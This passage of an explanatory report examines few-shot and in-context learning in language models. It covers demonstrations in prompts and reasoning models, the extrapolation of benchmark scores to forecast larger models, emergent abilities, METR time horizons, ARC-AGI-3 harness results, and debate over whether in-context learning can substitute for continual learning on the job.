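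Both collections have gaps that affect demonstrations in particular. The prompts come from public code, and companies may write their private ones differently. Programs that search a database for the most similar labelled cases add them at run time, so the stored template may contain only an empty slot for them. Basmov and colleagues also excluded prompts written for agents, which are probably the fastest-growing kind of prompt.

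In the survey of agents by Pan and colleagues, 52% of the deployed systems had prompts of fewer than 500 tokens, which leaves room for only a handful of short demonstrations after the instructions. Some prompts had more than 10,000 tokens. In interviews, the researchers found that long prompts mostly belonged to agents that deal with outside customers and need many rules about what they may do, so the length came from rules rather than examples. In 79% of the surveyed systems, people wrote the prompt by hand or with help from a language model, and only 9% used software that searches for a better prompt automatically. Such software often selects demonstrations by testing them, so its rarity is another small sign that few teams work systematically on their examples.

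None of these studies measured how the number of prompts containing demonstrations changed over time. The evidence suggests that demonstrations take up a smaller share of each prompt than they used to, but it doesn't show whether fewer developers use them.

### Do demonstrations hurt reasoning models?

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They made up a negligible share of the tokens on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and more than half by the end, so advice on prompting them now affects a large part of AI use.

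Before reasoning models existed, developers often got better answers by including demonstrations with worked solutions, a method called few-shot chain-of-thought prompting. The demonstrations led the model to write out its own steps. A reasoning model has learned to do this through changes to its weights during training, rather than from demonstrations in the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek produced one. The researchers started the training with thousands of examples of a readable thinking process, then used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. They then did another round of supervised fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning.

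DeepSeek's researchers were also concerned that few-shot chain-of-thought prompts might make a reasoning model perform worse, according to *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025). OpenAI's milder guidance for its reasoning models is to try a prompt without examples first and add a few if the output has to meet complicated requirements.

Experiments have given mixed answers on whether demonstrations help reasoning models. *Absurd World* (2026) tested models on reasoning problems set in worlds where an ordinary rule no longer holds, and on an unaltered version. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly without demonstrations. With them, its accuracy was between 88% and 98%, depending on the altered rule. Because the same model was tested with and without demonstrations, this is direct evidence that they can lower a reasoning model's accuracy.

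However, nearly all the other models got worse as well, and some non-reasoning models got much worse. Under one set of rules, Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% and Gemma 2 27B fell to 7%. Qwen 2.5 72B stayed almost perfect. Even with demonstrations, reasoning models were the most accurate group. These results suggest that something about these demonstrations or this task misled models in general, and they give no reason to single out reasoning models. Examples may work especially badly on problems that break a familiar rule, because a model that copies the pattern of an earlier answer can miss the change.

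*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* found that, contrary to DeepSeek's warning, in-context learning improved reasoning models. It also reduced overthinking, in which a model keeps checking and reconsidering long after reaching an answer. This result and DeepSeek's may have the same cause. A model that imitates a short worked solution in the prompt will reason less, which would save effort when the model would otherwise overthink, but cause errors when the problem needs more steps than the example did.

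A drop in the score can also come from the form of the answer. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) asked models to sort news articles into four categories and reply with only the category name. Writing L for length in tokens and k for the number of demonstrations, the length of its prompts is

L(prompt) ≈ L(instruction) + L(new article) + k × L(average demonstration)

The instruction comes first, so each added article puts more text between it and the model's answer. As the prompts grew, Llama 3.3 70B had trouble keeping to the required format. A program that accepts only an exact category name would count "This article is about sports" as a mistake, even though the model had classified the article correctly. This is a real problem for someone whose software needs the exact name, but a more tolerant program could fix it without removing any demonstrations.

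The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. It is sensible to test a current reasoning model on the same cases with and without demonstrations. The warnings mainly concern worked solutions rather than a few examples of an unusual output format.

### Benchmarks without demonstrations

After the GPT-3 paper, few-shot prompts also became the usual method for the knowledge and reasoning tests that developers report. For example, OpenAI's 2023 scores for GPT-4 came from prompts with five demonstrations on MMLU, ten on HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings), and 25 on the ARC science questions.

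A model that has only been pretrained needs examples in its prompt because it continues text and may respond to a bare question with another question. Later models are also trained to follow instructions, so a sentence describing the task is usually enough. In 2024 OpenAI released simple-evals, a set of evaluation programs that give the model a plain instruction and no examples. The company described few-shot prompts as a carryover from testing models without instruction training, and argued that zero-shot prompts better reflect how people use models. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very difficult questions, also has a standard prompt that describes the answer format but gives no examples.

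The change makes scores from different years harder to compare. If a model scored 70% with five demonstrations and its successor scores 80% with none, the 10-point difference understates the progress if demonstrations would have raised the newer model's score and overstates it if they would have lowered it. The change also means that developers publish fewer pairs of zero-shot and few-shot scores for the same model. Brown and colleagues used such pairs to measure how much GPT-3 gained from demonstrations.

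## Can few-shot test scores predict what larger models will do?

Few-shot scores averaged over many tasks rise fairly smoothly as models grow, and forecasters have extrapolated these averages with some success. Scores on single tasks are harder to predict, because some stay near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply. Even an accurate forecast of a score does not establish what the model could do outside the test.

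Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was the most detailed early attempt to predict how larger models would perform. It extended GPT-3's few-shot results to models that did not yet exist and estimated what they would cost to train.

### From test scores to training costs

Brown and colleagues had tested eight sizes of model on tasks in 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. Raw scores from different tests are not comparable, since random guessing gets half the answers right on a two-choice test and almost none on a translation test. Finnveden therefore rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means the best possible result:

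normalised score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

If chance is 25% and the maximum is 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 0.5. The maximum was partly guesswork. For tests with a published human score, Finnveden set it about 5% above that score. For translation, Finnveden guessed 55 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

Finnveden then averaged the 11 categories, giving each the same weight. Arithmetic had ten tests, compared with an average of about 4.5 per category, and its scores rose sharply at the largest model size, so weighting every test equally would have made progress seem to accelerate more than it did in most categories.

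The next step was to plot the scores against the logarithm of each model's prediction loss on held-out text, rather than against model size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. This made the small models unusually good for their size, so a trend based on size would understate how much a larger model gains when its developers balance size and data well. Using loss assumes that models that predict text equally well will also do equally well on the tests, whatever their size.

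On this plot, most categories rose in roughly straight lines at similar rates. Because no score can exceed its maximum, Finnveden fitted S-curves as well as straight lines, and considered the S-curves a better median guess. The choice matters most near the maximum. If a tenfold increase in computation raises the normalised score from 0.4 to 0.5, a straight line reaches 0.9 after 4 more tenfold increases and 0.95 after 4.5, while an S-curve through the same two points takes 5.4 and 7.3. The GPT-3 data included no scores in the range where the two curves clearly separate, so it could not show which was right.

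Finnveden estimated the cost of reaching a given loss with a scaling law that predicts loss from the number of weights, N, and training tokens, D. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations if the model reads each token once. For GPT-3, this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations. Finnveden assumed that a dollar buys 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so GPT-3's training run would cost about $1.3 million.

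### The forecast and the 2023 check

Finnveden concluded that near-optimal scores would require at least a thousand times GPT-3's training compute, at a cost of around $1 billion. Finnveden thought models would more likely than not reach those scores with 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. These figures assumed that developers would only enlarge the models of 2020. Accounting for better software, cheaper hardware and possible data shortages lowered the estimate to roughly $1 billion to $10 billion within five to ten years.

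In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a new scaling law, which takes its name from their model Chinchilla. It showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of data they used. Finnveden switched to this law in 2023:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The constant 1.69 is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which Finnveden used for the new plot. Google's PaLM model, for example, has 540 billion weights and trained on 780 billion tokens:

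406.4 / (5.4 × 10¹¹)^0.34 + 410.7 / (7.8 × 10¹¹)^0.28 ≈ 0.04 + 0.19 = 0.23

The data term is nearly five times the size term, so PaLM would have gained more from extra text than from extra weights. Its training took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the same formula, a model with the best balance of size and data could have reached the same loss with about 7 × 10²³, less than a third as many. Under the new law, any given score could therefore be reached with less computation.

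OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, so Finnveden placed it on the plot using an outside estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ training operations, about 60 times as many as for GPT-3. OpenAI had published GPT-4 scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks in the original forecast. GPT-4 scored above the trend on the ARC science questions and below it on DROP, a reading test with some arithmetic, and on WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. It was on the trend for HellaSwag. The average of the four was also on the trend, but only because the errors cancelled out. Finnveden had expected improvements in training methods to put GPT-4 above the trend, so an average on the trend was perhaps slightly disappointing.

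Epoch AI's broader analysis, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), supports the general approach. It covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance on two large collections of tasks, BIG-Bench and MMLU, followed a fairly smooth S-curve.

The four benchmarks in the GPT-4 check are now of little use for comparing strong models. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 96% on ARC, 95% on HellaSwag, 88% on WinoGrande and 81 points on DROP. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang of 1,186 models from a public leaderboard. On the older, easier benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, scores levelled off at around 7 billion weights, a twenty-fifth of GPT-3's size. Once scores on a test level off, a forecaster can no longer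 use it to check whether progress still follows the curve.

### What would near-optimal scores have meant?

Systems often pass a benchmark sooner than expected because its questions contain statistical regularities that give away the answers. Finnveden would therefore not have been very impressed by a fine-tuned model that matched people on any one of these tests, but would have been much more impressed by a single model that matched people on almost all of them with at most 100 examples of each in its prompt. With so few examples, a model has less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. Such a result would also suggest that the model could do many other tasks from a few examples, including some with economic value. GPT-3 already seemed more capable in use than its scores implied, so it was probably not solving the tests in an especially narrow way.

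Finnveden expected a model with near-optimal scores to make it fairly easy to automate customer service, routine personal-assistant work, and research tasks such as finding citations. Such a model would probably not be enough to automate most human work.

Fine-tuned systems give reason for caution. By 2020, Google's T5 had almost matched the human score on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, but nobody could use it as a general assistant. Few-shot testing makes such narrow success less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the model can still rely on patterns that a test shares with ordinary text. The human score can also be a low standard. When a question is ambiguous, the people who label it disagree, and a model can match their average by giving any plausible answer, which would not be enough for a business that needs consistent decisions. Finnveden replied that test designers often select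 difficult and ambiguous questions, so 90% on a benchmark might correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use, but offered no measurement to support this intuition.

### Biological anchors and effective horizon length

Finnveden also used the extrapolation to check a more ambitious forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report on when developers would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The report uses several "biological anchors", which are guesses at the necessary computation based on brains, human lifetimes or evolution. The part that matters here starts with the human brain:

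1. Estimate how many operations per second the brain performs, and multiply by ten in case artificial networks are less efficient.
2. Convert this into a number of weights, using the ratio between operations and weights in existing networks.
3. Use scaling laws to estimate how many training samples a network of that size needs.
4. Multiply by the computation each sample takes, which depends on the effective horizon length.

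The effective horizon length is the average amount of data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to its weights has improved its performance. Cotra measured it in "subjective seconds", the time a person would take to process the same data. GPT-3 gets feedback on every token, and a person reads a token in about a quarter of a second, so its horizon is about a quarter of a subjective second. If it takes an eight-hour day to find out whether a strategy for a task worked, the horizon is 28,800 subjective seconds, about 115,000 times as long. With the same number of weights and samples, training would take about 115,000 times as much computation.

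In Cotra's model, a network needs about as many weights to match people on short tasks as on long ones. Finnveden used this assumption to connect the two forecasts. If near-optimal few-shot scores roughly indicate human-level ability on one-token tasks, the size at which models reach those scores is an estimate of the size they need to match people on tasks of any length. That size was close to Cotra's median estimate, which Finnveden took as some evidence that the median was about right.

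The agreement was a weak test, because Cotra's 80% interval ran from 3 × 10¹¹ to 10¹⁸ weights, or from about GPT-3's size to several million times larger. Finnveden was also unsure whether horizon length is a coherent quantity. The Chinchilla law later made the two forecasts diverge. It lowered the estimated compute needed to reach a given test score, but it also implied that a brain-sized network needs far more training data. By Finnveden's calculation, the extra data raised the brain-based estimate's median compute requirement by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

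Cotra's main forecast, which put the median date for human-level AI in the 2050s, now seems much too late. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, based mainly on one study of image classifiers, but later estimates by Epoch AI put it at 200%. Cotra had written that this was the least researched part of the model. Because of this error and smaller ones in the same direction, Cotra expected effective compute (computation multiplied by efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later version of the model, the date for human-level AI moved to 2030. The choice of horizon length made little difference by comparison.

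The same numbers allow a rough check on Finnveden's forecast. GPT-4 used about 60 times GPT-3's compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year for three years, effective compute rose by a factor of about 60 × 27, or 1,600. This is slightly more than the three orders of magnitude that Finnveden gave as the minimum for near-optimal scores. GPT-4's scores on ARC and HellaSwag were close to the maximum, while its scores on WinoGrande and DROP were still some way below it. The forecast was therefore fairly accurate in terms of effective compute, but anyone who counted only raw compute would have expected these scores later.

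### Sudden jumps in few-shot scores

Smooth averages can hide abrupt changes on single tasks. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where GPT-3 models with 6, 13 and 175 billion weights had accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80%. Finnveden observed the same pattern in the arithmetic and word-unscrambling categories, and attributed it to their narrowness, since a model that has learned the method can apply it to nearly every question. Such jumps should mostly average out if useful work depends on a broad range of skills, but the average gives little warning of a dangerous or valuable ability that depends on one narrow skill.

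These jumps are usually called emergent abilities, a name that comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) by Jason Wei and colleagues. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Few-shot prompting seems to cause many of the jumps. Berti and colleagues report that Sheng Lu and others tested four families of models on 22 tasks in 2023. Without demonstrations, the models did little better than chance on all but two tasks, one of which mainly tested memory and the other grammar. Berti and colleagues doubt that this result still holds for newer models, which do far better on reasoning tests.

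Some researchers think the jumps come from the way people score the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, point out that an exact-match score requires every token of an answer to be right. If p is the probability of getting each token right and the answer has L tokens, then, treating the tokens as independent,

accuracy ≈ p^L,  while the average number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

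The table applies both formulas to a five-digit answer, with one token per digit.

| Probability of getting each digit right | Answers with all five digits right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 3 |
| 60% | 8% | 2 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0 |

The underlying skill improves in equal steps, but accuracy hardly changes at first and then rises sharply. A similar distortion affects multiple-choice tests. If a model raises the probability it gives the correct answer on a two-choice question from 49% to 51%, its score on that question changes from 0 to 1. The squared error, on which the Brier score is based, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

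Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones, with two demonstrations in each prompt. Accuracy jumped with model size, but the improvement was gradual when the researchers rescored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens. Testing on more questions revealed that even the small models were slightly more accurate than chance. In BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading.

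Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong but misses by 7,000. This is a fair point about whether the model can add, but a smooth measure is still useful for forecasting. If per-token accuracy, p, rises predictably in small models, a forecaster can calculate when p^L, the approximate chance of getting all L tokens right, will become large.

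Prediction is harder when even a continuous measure stays flat before it starts to improve. Du and colleagues found such cases in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They followed models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights through pretraining and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, two sets of exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a threshold. The improvement after that point may be gradual, but forecasters can't extrapolate it from the flat scores before it.

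Chance in training may explain some of the remaining jumps. Berti and colleagues report that Zhao and others (2026) trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one model per size would see a sudden jump from failure to success, and could at best forecast the probability of success at a given size.

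Sun and Wang found no sharp jumps when they compared thousands of models on 12 benchmarks. Their result is compatible with the others, because combining models with different training data and methods would smooth out a sharp jump within one model family.

### Using fine-tuning to predict a few-shot ability

If existing models all score at chance on a few-shot test, a forecaster needs another signal. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) use supervised training to get one. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve on a task at a higher pretraining loss than prompted models do, so the improvement appears in weaker models. Fine-tuning on more examples made it appear in even weaker models. By extrapolating this trend to very small training sets, they could estimate when prompting alone would succeed.

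They describe the relation between the score and the pretraining loss L as a flat line with a bend:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score near chance, A is the slope after the bend and E is the loss at which improvement begins. With B = 25, A = 100 and E = 1.8, for example, a model with a loss of 1.9 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%. The bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

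E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned snapshots of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion weights, on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas together. They then set D to the number of demonstrations in a few-shot prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which few-shot scores should begin to rise.

When checked against models with 7 and 13 billion weights on four benchmarks, every prediction was within 0.1 of the loss at which few-shot scores actually began to rise. Leaving out the later snapshots tested how far ahead the method works. For MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it could predict this point from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. For CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which test everyday knowledge and grammar, it needed models trained with about half.

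An error of 0.1 in the loss can mean a large error in the predicted model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, they predicted that few-shot success would begin at a loss 0.15 below that of the largest Llama 2 model, which has 70 billion weights. They estimated that a model would need about 325 billion weights to reach that loss. At that scale, an error of 0.1 would change the predicted size almost threefold. Nobody could check the prediction, because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

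A warning one or two doublings of compute ahead could still help a developer decide whether to test for a dangerous ability before the next training run. Forecasters can predict much further ahead once scores have started to rise. Snell and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the point where scores start to rise, and they expect their method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

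### How much training compute is few-shot prompting worth?

Demonstrations raise a model's score without further training, so forecasters can ask how much extra training compute would have had the same effect. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call this the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with demonstrations, and a model without them would need training compute C′ to match it, the gain is C′/C.

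They calculated the gain from the GPT-3 results. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of two models' training compute equals the ratio of their sizes. On CoQA, a test with questions about a conversation, the 6.7-billion-weight model with a few-shot prompt beat the 13-billion-weight model without demonstrations, which makes the gain about 2. They found a similar gain on PhysicalQA, a test of everyday physics, although the larger model had one demonstration on that test. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-weight model with a few-shot prompt beat even the largest model without demonstrations, which implies a gain of more than 26.

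The SuperGLUE figure is probably too high because every model scored zero on WiC without demonstrations. If the largest model had scored at chance on that task, its average would have been about 64.5 instead of 58.2, slightly above the smaller model's 63.6. The 13-billion-weight model would still have been ahead at 66.9, so the gain would be at least 13.

Davidson and colleagues stress that such a gain applies only to the benchmark tested, whereas more training usually improves a model at many things. Prompting also makes each answer take more compute, by a factor of 5 to 50 in their three examples. Their figures come from a 2020 model without instruction training, so demonstrations probably add less to a current one.

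New ways of using a model can improve performance as much as years of growth in compute, which matters for forecasting. Finnveden's curves included the benefit of few-shot prompting, but not of techniques invented later. For example, adding worked solutions to the demonstrations improved a 62-billion-weight PaLM model's results on some mathematics tests more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights would have. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this gain was equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute.

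### Forecasting in 2025 and 2026

Forecasters have recently relied less on question-and-answer benchmarks and more on the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, such as 80%. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, because there is always a longer task.

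In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, connected METR's measurements to Cotra's effective horizon length. A model gets billions of attempts at predicting the next token, but no developer can give it billions of attempts at starting a company, so long tasks should be among the last it learns. Cotra's quantity still differs from METR's, because it describes how much data it takes to evaluate a change in the weights during training, while METR's describes what a finished model can do.

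In early 2025, the best model succeeded 80% of the time on programming tasks that take people about 15 minutes, and METR found that this time horizon had been doubling every seven months. METR guessed that economically transformative AI would require a horizon of one month of work, or 167 hours, which is about 9.4 doublings from 15 minutes. Models would reach that horizon in the second half of 2030 if each doubling took seven months, or in late 2027 if each took three and a half.

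Progress has since been closer to the faster rate. METR (2026) reports that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months. But in the same article, one of the paper's main authors warns that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, and that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently. The AI Futures Project's forecasters also disagreed widely about the horizon an AI system would need to match the best human programmers. One gave a range extending up to 1,200 years, because success on METR's tasks might not carry over to real projects.

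## Does learning from context bring human-level AI closer?

Learning from context brings human-level AI closer to the extent that it can replace learning on the job. Most jobs require skills that no training set covers, such as following one employer's procedures or meeting one client's taste. If a model needed a separate training run for each of these, people would still have to do much of the work. The best models of late 2026 can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games in fewer moves than most people. Forecasters still disagree about whether models can learn a job in a similar way. Those who expect human-level AI soonest now base their forecasts mainly on the automation of AI research.

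### Was GPT-3 already sample-efficient?

In 2021, the usual view was that neural networks need far more data than people do. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, questioned this by estimating how often a fact had to appear in GPT-3's training text before the model could recall it. GPT-3 could identify several little-known members of an online community. If it had needed 10,000 mentions of each, every name would have appeared about once in every 30 million tokens of its training text, which seemed far too often. Kokotajlo found about 10,000 search results for many of the names and guessed that the training text contained only 100 to 1,000 mentions of each. The method was rough. GPT-3 could not identify an Estonian politician with 33,000 search results, so its training text may have favoured people connected with AI.

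Other participants had better evidence that large models can learn a lot from a single exposure. Privacy researchers had gotten a language model to reproduce strings that appeared in only one training document, though often several times within it. Someone who had often fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, reported that more than one pass through the data was almost always harmful.

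Ryan Carey proposed separating a model's total efficiency, which counts all its training data, from its marginal efficiency, which counts only the data it needs to learn a new task once trained. GPT-3's total efficiency was poor, because it was trained on over 1,000 times as much text as a person can read in a lifetime. But Carey argued that, once trained, it could learn a new text task as easily as a person. This overstated GPT-3's ability, since its few-shot scores ranged from near the record on some tasks to chance on others.

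Kokotajlo replied that the comparison of totals was unfair, because it counted only what people read. Someone who reads 500 tokens a minute for ten hours a week over 20 years takes in

500 × 60 × 10 × 52 × 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁸ tokens

This is a thousandth of GPT-3's 300 billion. But people also learn from what they see and hear. Another participant cited an estimate that the retina sends the brain 10 million bits per second. Over 20 years of 16-hour days, that is about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. At roughly 32 bits per token, GPT-3's training text contains about 10¹³ bits. By this count, the person has had about 400 times as much data as GPT-3.

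Carey objected that anyone who counts what people see must also count what they learn from it, such as walking, which GPT-3 could not do. Study techniques such as rehearsal should count in people's favour too, since they help people learn more from the same data. Kokotajlo answered that nobody had trained a brain-sized network on experience as varied as a person's, so nobody knew whether it would need more data than a person.

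The exchange did not settle this, but forecasts about jobs depend more on how much material a pretrained model needs to learn a new job than on how much text pretraining takes. A developer pays for pretraining once and can then copy the model. Even if pretraining takes a thousand lifetimes of text, the model could be a cheap worker if it then learned each new job from a few weeks of material.

### Erdil's test and ARC-AGI-3

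In 2023, another forecaster asked Ege Erdil, who expected human-level AI relatively late, whether a demonstration of sample-efficient in-context learning would change that view. Erdil said it would. The example was an AI system that became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play, in subjective time. If this happened by 2025, Erdil would probably move substantially toward the other forecaster's shorter timeline.

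An early candidate was SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D games using the screen image and written instructions. After training on many games, it did almost as well in a new game as an agent trained specifically on that game. But each of the 600 skills tested took at most ten seconds, and the result shows how well earlier training transferred, not how much the agent improved while playing.

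ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark launched in March 2026, comes closer to Erdil's test. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. The games require only basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

A model's score depends heavily on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. OpenAI was puzzled when its GPT-5.6 Sol model did badly, since the model had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes that helped. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available between moves, and the other compacted the conversation when it became long. In one game, no leading model had got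 past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, both ways. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it saved. The other harness preserved the model's reasoning. The table gives the score and the total cost of the test at four levels of reasoning effort.

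| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the test cheaper to run because the model needed fewer moves. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person tested. It described each game's workings as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100% with a harness of the second kind, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The winner of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, an open-source system that can run offline, scored 72.56%.

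Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to the harness software and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the model's launch. The harness does explain the 36-to-60-point gap between the two setups, so scores from different harnesses are not comparable. But preserving the model's reasoning gave it only what it had already worked out. A person who forgot most of their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The gap therefore shows how much the model's learning depends on what stays in its context.

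The benchmark meets part of Erdil's test because it directly compares AI's sample efficiency with people's, by counting actions. But its slow puzzles are quite different from a first-person shooter. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from November, Patel (2026) reports that Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games store, in 2027. Erdil still expects full automation to take much longer, with a median date of 2040. Erdil and Kokotajlo now disagree mainly about how fast AI could improve itself, and an AI mastering a new game would do little to resolve that.

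CL-bench is closer to office work. Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released this benchmark in early 2026. Its 1,899 tasks require a model to apply material from 500 contexts that it is unlikely to know from pretraining, such as the laws of an invented country. GPT-5.1, the best of the first ten models tested, solved about 24% of the tasks. An answer had to meet every item on a checklist, which averaged about 17 items. If the items were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would score about 24%. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since.

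### The macrophage argument

Unlike learning a game in one session, improving at a job over six months requires continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model has been deployed. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued in a popular June 2025 essay that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to general AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

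Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, illustrates the problem with a dinner conversation. A biologist described looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. In Patel's view, this reply overlooked that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for every small part of their job. The laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so a model trained on them might not work elsewhere, and the biologist's next task would need another model.

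Suppose the biologist spends ten minutes a week on this task and a fine-tuned model needs 500 labelled images. Like the shop's 500 messages, these would take just over four hours to label, which is as long as the biologist spends on the task in 25 weeks. Labelling eight images for a prompt takes four minutes. In-context learning would therefore save most of the labelling time if eight images were enough and the system retained the biologist's later corrections.

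Patel also sees a contradiction in AI companies paying for practice environments in which models learn to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. But it may cost less to teach a common skill once than to have every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools but replies that people underestimate how many skills are specific to a company. Training models to use Excel is thus weak evidence about whether they could learn such skills from context.

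Earlier predictions give some reason for caution about what in-context learning can achieve. Patel wrote that a demonstration of Google's Gemini 3 would have seemed, to people in 2020, certain proof that AI could automate half of knowledge work. People had thought that abilities such as few-shot learning, general understanding and reasoning would be enough. Models acquired these abilities, but most knowledge work still needed people. Patel expected the same to happen with continual learning, and thought that other missing abilities would become apparent by 2030.

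Patel estimated that continual learning at a human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Patel based this estimate on an analogy with in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and which has gradually improved since. Patel expected some company to release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and competitors to copy it soon after.

### Amodei's reply

In February 2026, Patel put this argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei thought that two existing methods "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. One is training on a very broad range of tasks, which produces general skills. The other is in-context learning, which he described as similar to human learning on the job but somewhat weaker and shorter-term.

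Amodei compared a million tokens of context to days or weeks of human reading. At 0.7 words per token and 250 words a minute, a million tokens take a person about 47 hours to read, a little over a working week. A new full-time employee works about 1,000 hours in six months, but spends much of that time waiting, repeating things or looking for information, so a week of well-chosen reading might cover most of what they learn, provided someone has written it down.

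Software is the best case for Amodei's view. A new programmer may take six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read it at the start of a task. Amodei said that unfamiliarity with the code was not among users' main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Patel objected that a codebase is an unusually complete written record and that few other jobs have one. Amodei replied that the model still learns from context what a person would have to learn on the job.

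So they disagree partly about how much of a job someone can put into text. Patel gave the example of video editors, who take months to learn the audience's preferences and Patel's own taste. Amodei expected a future model to study past interviews, audience comments and the history of edits, and to ask the staff questions. When Patel tried language models on a simpler task, finding good clips in a transcript, their work was seven out of ten. Unlike with an employee, Patel had no lasting way to help them improve.

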